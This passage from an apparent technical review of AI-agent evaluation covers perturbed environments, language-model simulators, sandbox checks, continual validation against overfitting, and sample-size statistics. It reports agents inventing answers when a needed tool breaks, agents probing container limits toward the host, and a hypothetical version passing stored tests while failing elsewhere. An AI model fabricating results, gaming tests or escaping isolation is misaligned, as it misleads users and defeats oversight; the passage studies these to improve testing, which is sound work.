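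The average score of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the first set and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the second, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with AGNI's drops, which are in percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, 88.0, and fell to 47.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3.

One of their cases shows how an agent can fail without meeting an error. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's shares traded at 17.1 times earnings, the target cost 4.5 times earnings, and the target earned 466 million dollars, so the answer was

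$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier conversation. It still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and a simulated user would have given it if asked. The agent did not look for the figure or ask for it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097, which is the price of the target.

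Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. This does not necessarily contradict AGNI's finding that two models recognized something unexpected in about 80% of runs, because the 80% includes successful runs and the 27 come only from failures of one model. The kind of change probably also matters. In a small analysis of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool or adding a fake one. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error, while one that relies on a false description may get a normal-looking reply.

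The altered tasks are less certain to be solvable here than in AGNI. A separate language model checked that each variant altered only one source, kept the goal, could still run and left a path to the answer. Where benchmarks had their own validators, these tested some of the same things. But Xu and colleagues did not require a worked solution to pass in every altered task, whereas AGNI does, so some of the measured loss could come from tasks that had become impossible. Each model also tried each version of a task only once, so the average over hundreds of runs is more reliable than any single pair of runs.

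### Changing what training made familiar

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure which conditions were familiar to it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own agents. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on simple map searches and calculations, one by having it imitate example runs and the other by reinforcement learning. Both did almost perfectly under familiar conditions. The researchers then ran both on a set of tests called OpenAgent, which changed the wording of requests, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject area.

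Both copies got worse, in different ways. The imitation-trained copy had learned to rely on tool names, so it often called a tool with a familiar name even when the description now forbade using it. When a reply contained an instruction to switch to another tool, it tended to carry on as if the first call had worked. The copy trained by reinforcement learning handled both changes better. But both copies did much worse when the tools had to run in the opposite order from training, even though the tools' instructions stated the new order.

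Unlike AGNI, OpenAgent includes impossible tasks. If a necessary tool breaks and there is no substitute, the right response is to say so. The imitation-trained copy ignored the error and gave an answer. The other copy often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that this copy's training rewarded only completed tasks and so did not teach it to stop.

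Tests that include only solvable variants have a serious gap, because an agent that never gives up, even when a task is impossible, can score very well on them. Testers can add impossible variants and report those results separately, as with the robot's runs in corridors that were too narrow.

Lv and colleagues then added altered runs to the imitation data, including some that end in a refusal. In the test with a broken tool, correct refusals rose from almost none to more than 97%. The copy still completed solvable tasks instead of refusing everything. On the hardest solvable tests, its accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower than under familiar conditions. With the same amount of training but no altered runs, the drop was 28 to 50 points.

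### Changing the environment during a run

In the studies so far, the testers usually change the environment before the agent starts. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) keep changing it while the agent works. The agent plays a game on a square grid, where it must collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. It sees only the squares around it, sometimes wrongly, and some squares have hidden rules. Hazards spread, the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's own moves become less reliable.

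None of the five models won more than half of its games at any grid size. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the smallest grid, with 50%, and Qwen3 won one of its 150 games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that the models' ranking is unstable, because different models led at different sizes. The evidence for this is weak because each model played only 50 games per size. A score near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the leads were no larger than 6 points.

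Their main results also lack a comparison with an unmodified game, so readers can't tell how many losses came from the changes and how many from the puzzle. Some changes probably had little chance to affect the result. On the smallest grid, the games that the four stronger models won lasted 23 to 43 steps on average, so many of them must have ended before the first forced move and long before the agent's own moves deteriorated. Testers who schedule changes during a run should check how many runs were still going when each change arrived.

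When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched on one difficulty at a time, some difficulties seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the map that way. This is plausible, but each setting had only five games, so a single win changed the score by 20 points.

### Letting a language model simulate the environment

All these variants need working software, which takes time to build. A faster method is to have a language model imitate the software. For example, when the agent sends a request to cancel an order, the model writes the reply that a shop's system might give. Testers can then create a new environment by describing it, much as they can with a learned world model for a robot.

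In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such imitations are. They gave seven models an environment's complete current state, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the stored data. They then compared these predictions with the results of running the real code in 400 cases from 167 environments. The models answered without extended reasoning.

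The models got the stored data right in 99–100% of cases where the tool call changed nothing, but got all of it right in only 10–23% of cases where the call changed something. The lower figure depends on the mix of cases, since two thirds of those with changes involved three to six separate changes. With one or two changes, the models were right 22–50% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable. For example, if a tool records the exact time it ran, no model can work this out from the code. Liu and colleagues warn that some of their finer comparisons rest on only four to six cases.

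In cases with at least three changes where the stored data came out wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. For example, when an agent books a clinic appointment, the simulator might reply "confirmed" but leave the slot free. A grader that inspects the stored data will then fail the agent, even though it did its job. An agent that later books the same slot for another patient may pass, although the real system would have refused the booking.

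AGNI and AgentPerturb also rely on language models, but mainly to write the changes before the test. Ordinary software then runs most of the environment, and checks can catch a badly written change before any agent is tested on it. If a language model imitates the software instead, it can introduce a new error at every step of every run. Testers can limit these errors by keeping files and databases in real software and using language models for conversation, where there is no single correct reply. A simulated customer can still make mistakes, such as volunteering information that the agent should have had to ask for.

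### Rechecking the isolation

Singh and colleagues advise running generated environments and agents' commands with suitable isolation and access controls. Each variant needs its own check, because its permissions, tools or network settings may differ from those of the original container. In the package-installer task, the agent can finish only if the container can reach a source of packages, but a variant that allows too much network access may also let the agent reach other computers.

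Altered environments also give agents more reason to test the limits of the container, since they must get around an obstacle to succeed. An agent that can't write to its usual folder may look for another, and could find one that the container shares with the tester's computer.

Testers can automate much of the check with a script that runs inside the finished container before the agent starts. The script tries to contact outside addresses, open files on the host computer and use any passwords it finds. Every attempt should fail except those the task requires. Testers have to rerun the script after any repair to the variant, because the repair may have loosened a permission to get the reference solution working.

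## Renewing scenarios as the system changes

The tests described so far cover one version of a system. But the makers of the hospital robot will keep changing it, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may produce several versions in an hour. If every version is tested on the same held-out scenarios, those scenarios gradually stop being unseen.

### How a fixed set wears out

Developers learn something about the stored scenarios from each result. A score shows how much their last change helped in those scenarios. A pass or fail gives them less information, but they still keep the changes that passed and build on them. Some of these helped only because of incidental features of the stored scenarios, and those changes remain in every later version.

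In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and kept half of the records as a holdout set. Because the numbers were unrelated to the labels, no rule could correctly label new records more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst measured each variable's correlation with the label and kept the variable only if the correlation had the same sign in both halves of the data and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. It then added up 500 of the remaining variables, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predicted each label from the sign of the total. These predictions were right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set.

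Simple arithmetic explains the figure. About 5% of useless variables pass the check by luck, which leaves roughly 500. Their correlations in the holdout set average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Adding 500 of them gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, so the share of correct predictions is

$$\Phi(7.6 / 22.4) = \Phi(0.34) \approx 63\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst had learned only whether each variable passed. One such answer is almost worthless, but 10,000 of them were enough to produce 13 points of imaginary accuracy. A team that tries forty small changes to a robot and keeps those that helped on the stored scenarios makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

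A proposer who can read the stored tests can do much worse in one step. Sun, Zeng and Wang introduced continual validation in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. They describe a version that copies a valid method's decision on every stored test and makes the wrong decision on everything else. It gets the same score as the valid method on the stored tests, but its error rate on new data is 100%. A robot could do this by recognizing the eight stored floor plans and driving carefully in those but recklessly everywhere else.

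Few engineers would build such a version on purpose, but ordinary tuning moves a system partway towards one. If a team loosens a safety threshold step by step and keeps the loosest setting that still passes, that setting probably passed partly because the stored tests happened to be easy for it to pass.

### Why fresh tests are not enough

Drawing new scenarios for each version stops developers from tuning to the old ones. It doesn't stop bad versions from passing by luck if they get enough attempts. Suppose a bad version has a 2% chance of passing a fresh test. If the developers propose 100 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is

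$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

With only ten bad versions among the hundred, the chance is still about 18%. Sun, Zeng and Wang calculate that after 14 bad proposals, tests at the conventional 95% confidence level are more likely than not to have accepted at least one. At 99.5% confidence, this takes 139 proposals, which an automated developer could make in a few days.

### Continual validation, step by step

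Sun, Zeng and Wang designed their procedure for AI analysts, which are agents that read a study's data and decide whether it supports a claim. For a generic drug, the claim might be that it delivers as much of the active substance to the body as the original. Each decision tests the null hypothesis that the claim is false. The analyst makes a Type I error when it rejects a null hypothesis that is true, for example by declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of this error. The analyst can also decline to make the claim or pass the study to a person, and neither counts as a Type I error.

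A simulator is useful here because the testers know the right answer. They can simulate a study with 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out, and set the generic drug's true exposure exactly at the limit where it no longer counts as equivalent. Any claim of equivalence is then an error. For each proposed update, the testers:

1. Freeze the new version, including its language model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds.
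2. Add scenarios if the version uses information that the existing scenarios don't vary.
3. Set the error allowance for this update, and fix how many datasets to simulate in each scenario.
4. Simulate new datasets in every scenario, and run both the new version and a fixed reference method on them.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the version's error rate in each scenario, meaning a figure that is unlikely to be below the true rate.
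6. Deploy the version only if every bound is at or below a set level, and otherwise keep the current one.
7. Report the result to the developer, and use a smaller allowance next time.

The order of steps 1 and 4 prevents overfitting to the datasets, because nobody can tune a frozen version to data that don't exist yet. The shrinking allowance deals with repeated attempts. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate for each decision and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of *ever* approving a bad version. The researchers use $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.005$, and reserve $\delta_0 = 0.001$ of the latter for errors in measuring the reference method. Update number $r$ receives the allowance

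$$\delta_r = \frac{6(\delta - \delta_0)}{\pi^2 r^2} \approx \frac{0.00243}{r^2}.$$

| Update | Chance allowed of passing a bad version |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.24% |
| 2nd | 0.061% |
| 10th | 0.0024% |
| 100th | 0.000024% |

The constant $6/\pi^2$ keeps the sum of the allowances at or below 0.004, however many updates arrive, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$.

The bounds have to stay at or below a validation level slightly stricter than the target:

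$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \delta}{1 - \delta} = \frac{0.045}{0.995} \approx 0.0452.$$

The main theorem then states that

$$\Pr(\text{some version passes with an error rate above } \alpha' \text{ in a tested scenario}) \le \delta_0 + \sum_{r \ge 1} \delta_r = \delta.$$

A bad version exceeds 0.0452 in at least one scenario, so it can pass only if the bound for that scenario comes out too low. Because the testers draw the data after the freeze, this happens with probability at most $\delta_r$. Adding the probabilities over all updates proves the result, which holds even if the developer is trying to get a bad version approved. More scenarios don't require a smaller allowance, because a bad version has to pass in every scenario.

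The theorem also limits the error rate of each later decision, provided the study resembles a tested scenario. In the worst case, the version in use is bad with probability 0.005 and always wrong when bad, so the error rate is $0.0452 + 0.9548 \times 0.005 = 0.05$.

Failed attempts use up allowances too. If only deployed versions counted, a developer could keep submitting bad versions at the same allowance until one passed, and the 87% problem would return.

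The drawback is that some good versions fail. Suppose a version makes 22,000 false claims in 500,000 simulated studies of one scenario, a rate of 4.40%. At the first update, the upper bound on its rate is about 4.49%, so it passes. With 22,250 false claims, the bound is about 4.54% and the version fails, although its true rate may well be acceptable. A version whose true rate equals the validation level will almost always fail, however many studies the testers simulate.

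Running the reference method on the same datasets reduces the number of simulated studies needed in step 5. The testers already have a limit on the reference method's error rate, so they need only measure how often the new version makes a false claim that the reference method doesn't. The researchers calculate that, at the first update, testers need 1,414 simulated studies per scenario for a version that never adds such claims, compared with 28,008 if they measure its error rate from scratch. By the thousandth update, the smaller number rises only to 4,050.

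### Two experiments with a language model as developer

Sun, Zeng and Wang tried the procedure on two analysts. One decides whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original, and the other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. In each of ten rounds, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update meant to make the analyst more useful. The researchers ran this twenty times under each of five rules for deployment:

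- *No validation* deploys every update that runs.
- The *static benchmark* tests each update on the same stored datasets, at 95% confidence.
- The *improvement test* deploys an update if it detects more real effects, without checking for false claims.
- *Learn then Test* checks a fixed menu of settings once, before the first update, and allows only those that passed.
- *Continual validation* follows the steps above.

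The table shows how many runs ever deployed a version with an error rate above 0.05, and the highest error rate of any deployed version. Power is the share of real effects that the final version detects. The researchers compare it with the power under an ideal rule that uses each version's true error rate.

| Rule | Drug: runs above 0.05 | Drug: highest rate | Drug: relative power | Shop: runs above 0.05 | Shop: highest rate | Shop: relative power |
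|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 0.098 | 129% | 12 of 20 | 0.183 | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0.060 | 90% | 0 of 20 | 0.044 | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 0.098 | 134% | 19 of 20 | 0.817 | 255% |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 0.045 | 52% | 0 of 20 | 0.043 | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0.045 | 82% | 0 of 20 | 0.044 | 96% |

The figures above 100% come from versions that detect more real effects because they make claims too readily. The worst version under the improvement test checked the results every day and launched if any of several metrics or customer groups looked good. It would have launched a useless feature 82% of the time.

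Under continual validation, the developer often improved its design after a refusal. In one run, it proposed daily checks for the shop, and the testers refused them with an upper bound of 0.170. It later wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and applied a slightly stricter threshold on the last day. That rule passed with a bound of 0.0416. Learn then Test could not have deployed this rule, because it was not among its candidates.

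The static benchmark did better than one might expect from the theory. It was safe in the shop experiment, with slightly more power than continual validation. In the drug experiment, its error rates were excessive only in scenarios missing from the stored set. These scenarios were studies of drugs whose effects vary by about 30% within a person, the level at which a regulatory rule switches between two sets of limits. Continual validation added such scenarios in step 2, once an update used the measured variability.

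These failures are therefore evidence for adding scenarios, but they provide little evidence about the value of drawing new data. The stored set had 500,000 datasets per scenario, so there was very little noise to overfit in ten rounds. A benchmark of a hundred simulated hospitals would be overfitted much faster, because chance alone typically changes its scores by four points.

Twenty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The much stronger limit of 0.5% comes from the theorem.

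Each validation in the drug experiment simulated about 447 million studies in 18 minutes on one graphics processor, which was possible because the researchers ran only the code that makes the final decision. They estimate that running the full agent, with its language model, on 500,000 studies would cost about $750,000 for a single scenario. Running only the decision code is sound because the surrounding software restricts the language model to either running that code or passing the study to a person. To check that the agent followed the code, the researchers ran the full agent on 14 studies, and it reached the expected decision each time.

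The hospital robot has no such shortcut, because its decisions depend on everything it senses along the way. Its makers could still apply the method to collisions, since it needs only a valid upper bound on some error rate. But 28,008 ten-minute deliveries amount to 194 days of simulated operation for each scenario, so the makers would probably have to accept a looser bound or test fewer versions.

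### Versions that misbehave between the test points

New datasets don't prevent overfitting to the list of scenarios. The drug scenarios used 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. A version of the system can match the current analysis at those three sizes and apply looser standards at every other size, and no amount of new data at those three sizes will reveal the difference.

The remedy is to draw extra scenarios at random after each freeze and use them for that round only. To test this, Sun, Zeng and Wang wrote four harmful updates, which relaxed the analysis only at sizes between or beyond the fixed ones, and submitted them with six ordinary updates. They repeated this three times with different simulated data. With the fixed scenarios alone, the procedure deployed all four harmful updates every time, and error rates at the untested sizes reached 0.098. With random scenarios added, it rejected all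 four every time. It deployed the same five ordinary updates in both cases.

The number of random scenarios rose from 113 in the first round to 203 in the tenth. The researchers chose these numbers so that, with 99% probability, every deployed version would stay within the validation level on all the fixed scenarios and on at least 95% of the distribution used to draw the random ones. Testing can still miss a fault that affects few scenarios. A version that misbehaves in 4% of scenarios has about a 1% chance of passing all 113 random ones ($0.96^{113} \approx 0.01$), and a version that misbehaves in 1% has about a 32% chance.

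None of the versions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed and that passed on the fixed scenarios misbehaved in this way. In twenty further runs with random scenarios, relative power was 79%, against 82% with fixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Random scenarios therefore protect against a developer who learns the grid, with little apparent loss of power, but that protection wasn't needed in ten rounds with this developer.

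### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem applies to the scenarios that the testers simulate. In the drug experiment, simulated volunteers dropped out at random. The researchers later tried the deployed versions on studies where volunteers with unusually high or low first readings were more likely to leave, and error rates reached 0.058. The updates were not the only cause, because the starting version reached 0.059 on one dataset under the same kind of dropout. The researchers excluded this kind of dropout from the random scenarios for that reason, so those scenarios offer no protection against it, as with the steel lift doors.

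The guarantee also assumes that simulated studies follow the same distribution as real ones, and that a version can't distinguish between them. The guarantee limits false claims but doesn't ensure that the analyst is useful, since a version that refers every study to a person would satisfy it.

Some changes after deployment also invalidate the validation result. An analyst that remembers earlier studies becomes a new version after each one, so its memory has to stay frozen between updates. If a provider silently replaces the language model, the tested version may no longer be the one in use, unless the software limits the model as it did in the experiments. If an analyst's results vary between runs, users must not rerun it until it makes the claim they want. An updated version also can't decide the study that prompted the update, because its developer may have written it to give a particular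 answer in that study.

### When new scenarios are scarce

Sometimes testers can't generate new cases on demand. For example, the robot's makers may have scans of only 400 real hospitals. Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* lets developers use such a set many times by limiting what each use reveals. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it returns the training figure. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

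Developers learn almost nothing about the holdout data when the two figures agree, so they can ask many questions as long as few of their versions overfit. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size $n$ of the holdout set, but the number of overfitted versions must stay below roughly $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method for confirming scientific hypotheses, describes the limit on overfitted versions as a restriction of the approach. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment with Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared.

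The proof, however, requires far more data than the experiment used. For $m$ questions, a budget of $B$, answers accurate to within $\tau$ and an overall failure probability of $\beta$, the simpler version of their result requires about

$$n \ge \frac{1536\, B \ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of ten percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, the reusable holdout's theoretical guarantee requires nearly 14 million scenarios. A standard bound for fresh samples requires about 415 new scenarios per question, or 41,500 in total. Dwork and colleagues say their theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout records. Even so, testers with a good generator will usually do better drawing new scenarios and keeping the reusable holdout for scanned hospitals and recorded road traffic.

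Thresholdout protects an estimate of average performance, which may hide a bad result in one kind of hospital. Continual validation checks each scenario separately, and the results determine whether the system is deployed.

### What feedback to release

If the testers draw new data for every version, they can report the decision, the bounds and the worst scenario, and even hand over the simulated datasets after the round. These reports then only help the developer propose acceptable versions. In one of the shop runs, the developer saw a refusal with a bound of 0.0498, guessed that the limit was about 0.04 and kept its later proposals below that. If the testers reused a stored benchmark, a developer could use such reports to tune a version to the noise. Even with new data, the testers must keep the random seeds and scenarios of future rounds secret.

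Testers who reuse scenarios should give much less feedback. A table of passes and fails for 100 scenarios contains up to 100 yes-or-no answers, while a release decision contains one. Over ten versions, there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of release decisions, but up to $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of tables. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of possible sequences multiplies the risk of a misleading result, so testers can correct for 1,024 sequences but not for $2^{1000}$.

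Developers still need details to fix a fault. The testers can look for a similar failure among the scenarios set aside for development and share that one with the developers. For example, if the robot hit a visitor near a lift in a held-out hospital, the testers can build a lift lobby in a development hospital and see whether the robot hits a visitor there too.

### When to retire scenarios

After developers have watched a held-out scenario or received logs from it, it can still be useful as a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't come back. The testers should move it to the regression set, report its results separately and draw a new held-out scenario to replace it.

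Developers can check whether a reused set of scenarios overstates the system's performance by running the current version on the old scenarios and on an equal number of new ones from the same generator. Suppose a robot succeeds in 352 of 400 old scenarios (88%) and 320 of 400 new ones (80%). Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the old score is probably inflated, and the developers should stop reporting it.

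Deleting scenarios is riskier, because a team may be tempted to remove the ones that its system fails. In continual validation, the testers never delete permanent scenarios, and they simulate new data for them each time. The amount of simulation therefore grows. In the drug experiment, the set went from 360 scenarios to as many as 936. The robot's makers might reasonably delete the scenario for a hospital that has closed, but they should write down the rules for deletion before they see the next version's results. If a condition has only become rarer, they can lower its weight in the average and keep the scenario as a separate check.

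### Keeping a fixed subset to compare versions

Scores from different rounds are hard to compare when the scenarios change. If version 12 scores 80% and version 13 scores 84% on different sets of 400 scenarios, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The makers can instead run both versions on the same new scenarios. Suppose only version 13 succeeds in 6% of them and only version 12 succeeds in 2%. The difference is again 4 points, but its standard error is about 1.4 points, because the scenarios on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

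For comparisons over several years, the makers can also keep a small fixed set of scenarios that they run rarely and never use to approve a version. The scores on this set will show a trend, which they can check occasionally by running both an old version and the current one on new scenarios.

If they do want to approve versions on a fixed set, they need a stricter rule. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose one called REUSE. It tells the developer only which candidate, if any, replaces the current version, and it demands stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. In round $t$, after $p$ replacements and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets the error allowance

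$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of rounds in which the earlier replacements could have happened, and the powers of $K$ count the candidates that could have won those rounds. Suppose the robot's makers test eight candidates per round on 10,000 fixed scenarios, with $\alpha = 0.05$, and each candidate's result differs from the current version's in 10% of the scenarios. The researchers' formula for the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect gives about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and about 2.9 points by round 50, after five replacements.

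Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that modified a program for classifying forest cover over 200 rounds. Under other rules for choosing versions, up to 20.7% of replacements were not real improvements, but REUSE made no such false replacements. Its final programs performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so the false replacements did little lasting damage to average performance in this experiment. They would matter more to a robot maker that has to defend each release to a hospital.

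The makers should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, whichever set they use. If each release is allowed to score one point lower than the last, ten releases can lose ten points without any of them failing a test.

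## How many scenarios are needed and what a pass supports

Suppose the hospital robot's makers freeze a version, draw 100 new hospitals from $D$ and run the robot ten times in each. It succeeds in 740 of the 1,000 runs. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error assumes that all 1,000 runs are independent, but ten runs in one hospital are not independent evidence about hospitals in general. The formula's result of 74% plus or minus 2.7 points therefore does not establish that the robot meets a buyer's requirement of 70%.

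### Why repeated runs count for less

Only sensor noise and timing change between the ten runs in one hospital. If the robot gets stuck at a badly lit lift on the first run, it will probably get stuck there on the other nine, so those nine add little evidence about how it would perform in another hospital.

Let $P_h$ be the robot's success rate in hospital $h$. Across $D$, these rates have an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$. Single runs also vary within a hospital, with average variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the two variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. The correlation between two runs in the same hospital is

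$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

With $n$ hospitals and $T$ runs in each, averaging reduces the first variance by a factor of $n$ and the second by a factor of $nT$. The variance of the overall success rate is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nT}\,\bigl[1 + (T-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The bracket gives the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. If $\rho = 0.5$, it equals $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as $1{,}000 / 5.5 \approx 182$ independent ones. The margin becomes

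$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{182}} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}.$$

The interval now runs from about 68% to 80%, and the makers can't claim at this confidence that the robot meets the 70% requirement.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. A robot that succeeds 92% of the time in three quarters of hospitals and 20% of the time in the rest would produce roughly that value. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the same correlation for software agents that answer research questions, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of questions and from 0.50 to 0.71 on another.

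Even their paper leaves the correlation out of its recommended confidence interval, which divides by the total number of runs as if all were independent. In one of their tests, GPT-5 answered 86 questions, and the correlation between runs on the same question was 0.745. With 64 runs per question, the recommended interval would be about seven times too narrow as a guide to performance on new questions.

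The makers can avoid the problem without estimating $\rho$. They calculate one success rate for each hospital, treat the 100 rates as their data, and divide the standard deviation of those rates by $\sqrt{100}$. This works only if the hospitals are independent draws. If several share a floor plan, the makers should average the rates within each floor plan and use those averages as the data instead.

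If two runs on the same map had a correlation of just 0.05 (an invented figure), the 109,600 runs across five maps in the RoboVAST experiments would be worth only about 100 independent runs for predicting performance in new buildings. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* also warns against treating results as independent when the tests share modelling errors. All the robot's hospitals come from one simulator, so adding more hospitals would not average out the simulator's errors.

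### More hospitals or more runs

In the variance formula, extra runs shrink only the second term. Even with a million runs in each of the same 100 hospitals, the margin would fall only from 6.4 to 6.1 points, because the information can never exceed that of $n/\rho = 200$ independent runs. The makers do much better by spreading the same 1,000 runs over more hospitals:

| Hospitals | Runs in each | Equivalent independent runs | Margin |
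|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 19 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

If the success rate stays at 74%, the makers need a margin of error of 4 points to show that the robot meets the 70% requirement. They could get it from about 254 hospitals with ten runs each, or from 462 hospitals with one run each. The second option takes less than a fifth as many runs.

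Besides separating systematic failures from flukes, repeated runs make sense when hospitals are expensive, for instance because someone has to check each floor plan by hand. If preparing a hospital costs as much as $c$ runs, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$T = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs in each. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a preparation cost of 16 runs, this gives four. A generator that produces hospitals almost for free makes one or two runs the better choice.

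### When there are no failures

For collisions, the makers hope to see no failures at all. Suppose the robot completes one run in each of 300 independently drawn scenarios without touching anyone. If its true collision rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The makers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ independent successes give an upper bound of $3/n$ on the failure rate.

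The bound depends on the draws being independent. If the makers had run the robot ten times in each of 30 hospitals and seen no failures, they could not have measured the correlation between runs in the same hospital. The safe course would be to count only the 30 hospitals, which gives an upper bound of 9.5%.

It also holds only for the distribution from which the scenarios were drawn. Suppose the robot collides on every delivery under emergency lighting and on no others. If emergency lighting makes up 1% of $D$, the robot has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 scenarios. But a hospital with an unreliable power supply might use emergency lighting for 10% of its deliveries, and the robot would collide on all of those, ten times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

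Extending a test because a run ended in a collision makes it easier for a robot that should fail to pass. The makers could have planned from the start to run 473 scenarios and allow one collision, which also supports a bound of 1%. But if they plan for 300 and extend the test to 473 only after seeing one collision, a robot with a collision rate of exactly 1% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that this kind of significance test doesn't permit an extension. After a serious failure, the makers have to change the system and start a new test.

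For rare and fatal failures, the same arithmetic gives very large numbers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is no higher than that of American drivers.

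A simulator makes such distances feasible. A thousand simulated cars running at normal speed would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months, and faster computers would shorten this. But the result would put an upper limit on the death rate only in simulated traffic.

### Does scenario-based testing lack a statistical foundation?

Car makers prefer to test vehicles in chosen, mostly difficult scenarios rather than accumulate miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that current practice leaves four questions open: when to stop testing, how much risk remains after a pass, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than random driving does, and how simulator errors affect the answer.

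Testers often stop when they reach a coverage target, such as testing every pair of factor values. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage describes which scenarios the testers tried and doesn't convert into a probability of crashing. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices. If the robot's makers had divided corridor widths into eight levels instead of four, they would have needed more tests to reach the same coverage, even though the robot and the hospitals were the same.

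A study of large IBM software systems found that more than 60% of faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand such faults prevents as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A search that finds many faults may therefore improve safety less than a random test that finds a few faults that often cause failures.

They also show mathematically that neither approach always wins. A version of their argument for the hospital robot might go as follows. The makers have 200 runs, each in a new scenario, and can either draw them all from $D$ or sort the scenarios into ten groups and run 20 from each. One group contains all deliveries under emergency lighting and another all deliveries in daylight. The robot has one fault, which the makers will repair if they see it:

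| Fault | Share of real deliveries that fail | Chance that 200 random draws miss it | Chance that 20 runs per group miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in half of deliveries under emergency lighting (1% of all deliveries) | 0.5% | 37% | about one in a million |
| Fails in 3% of deliveries in daylight (40% of all deliveries) | 1.2% | 9% | 54% |

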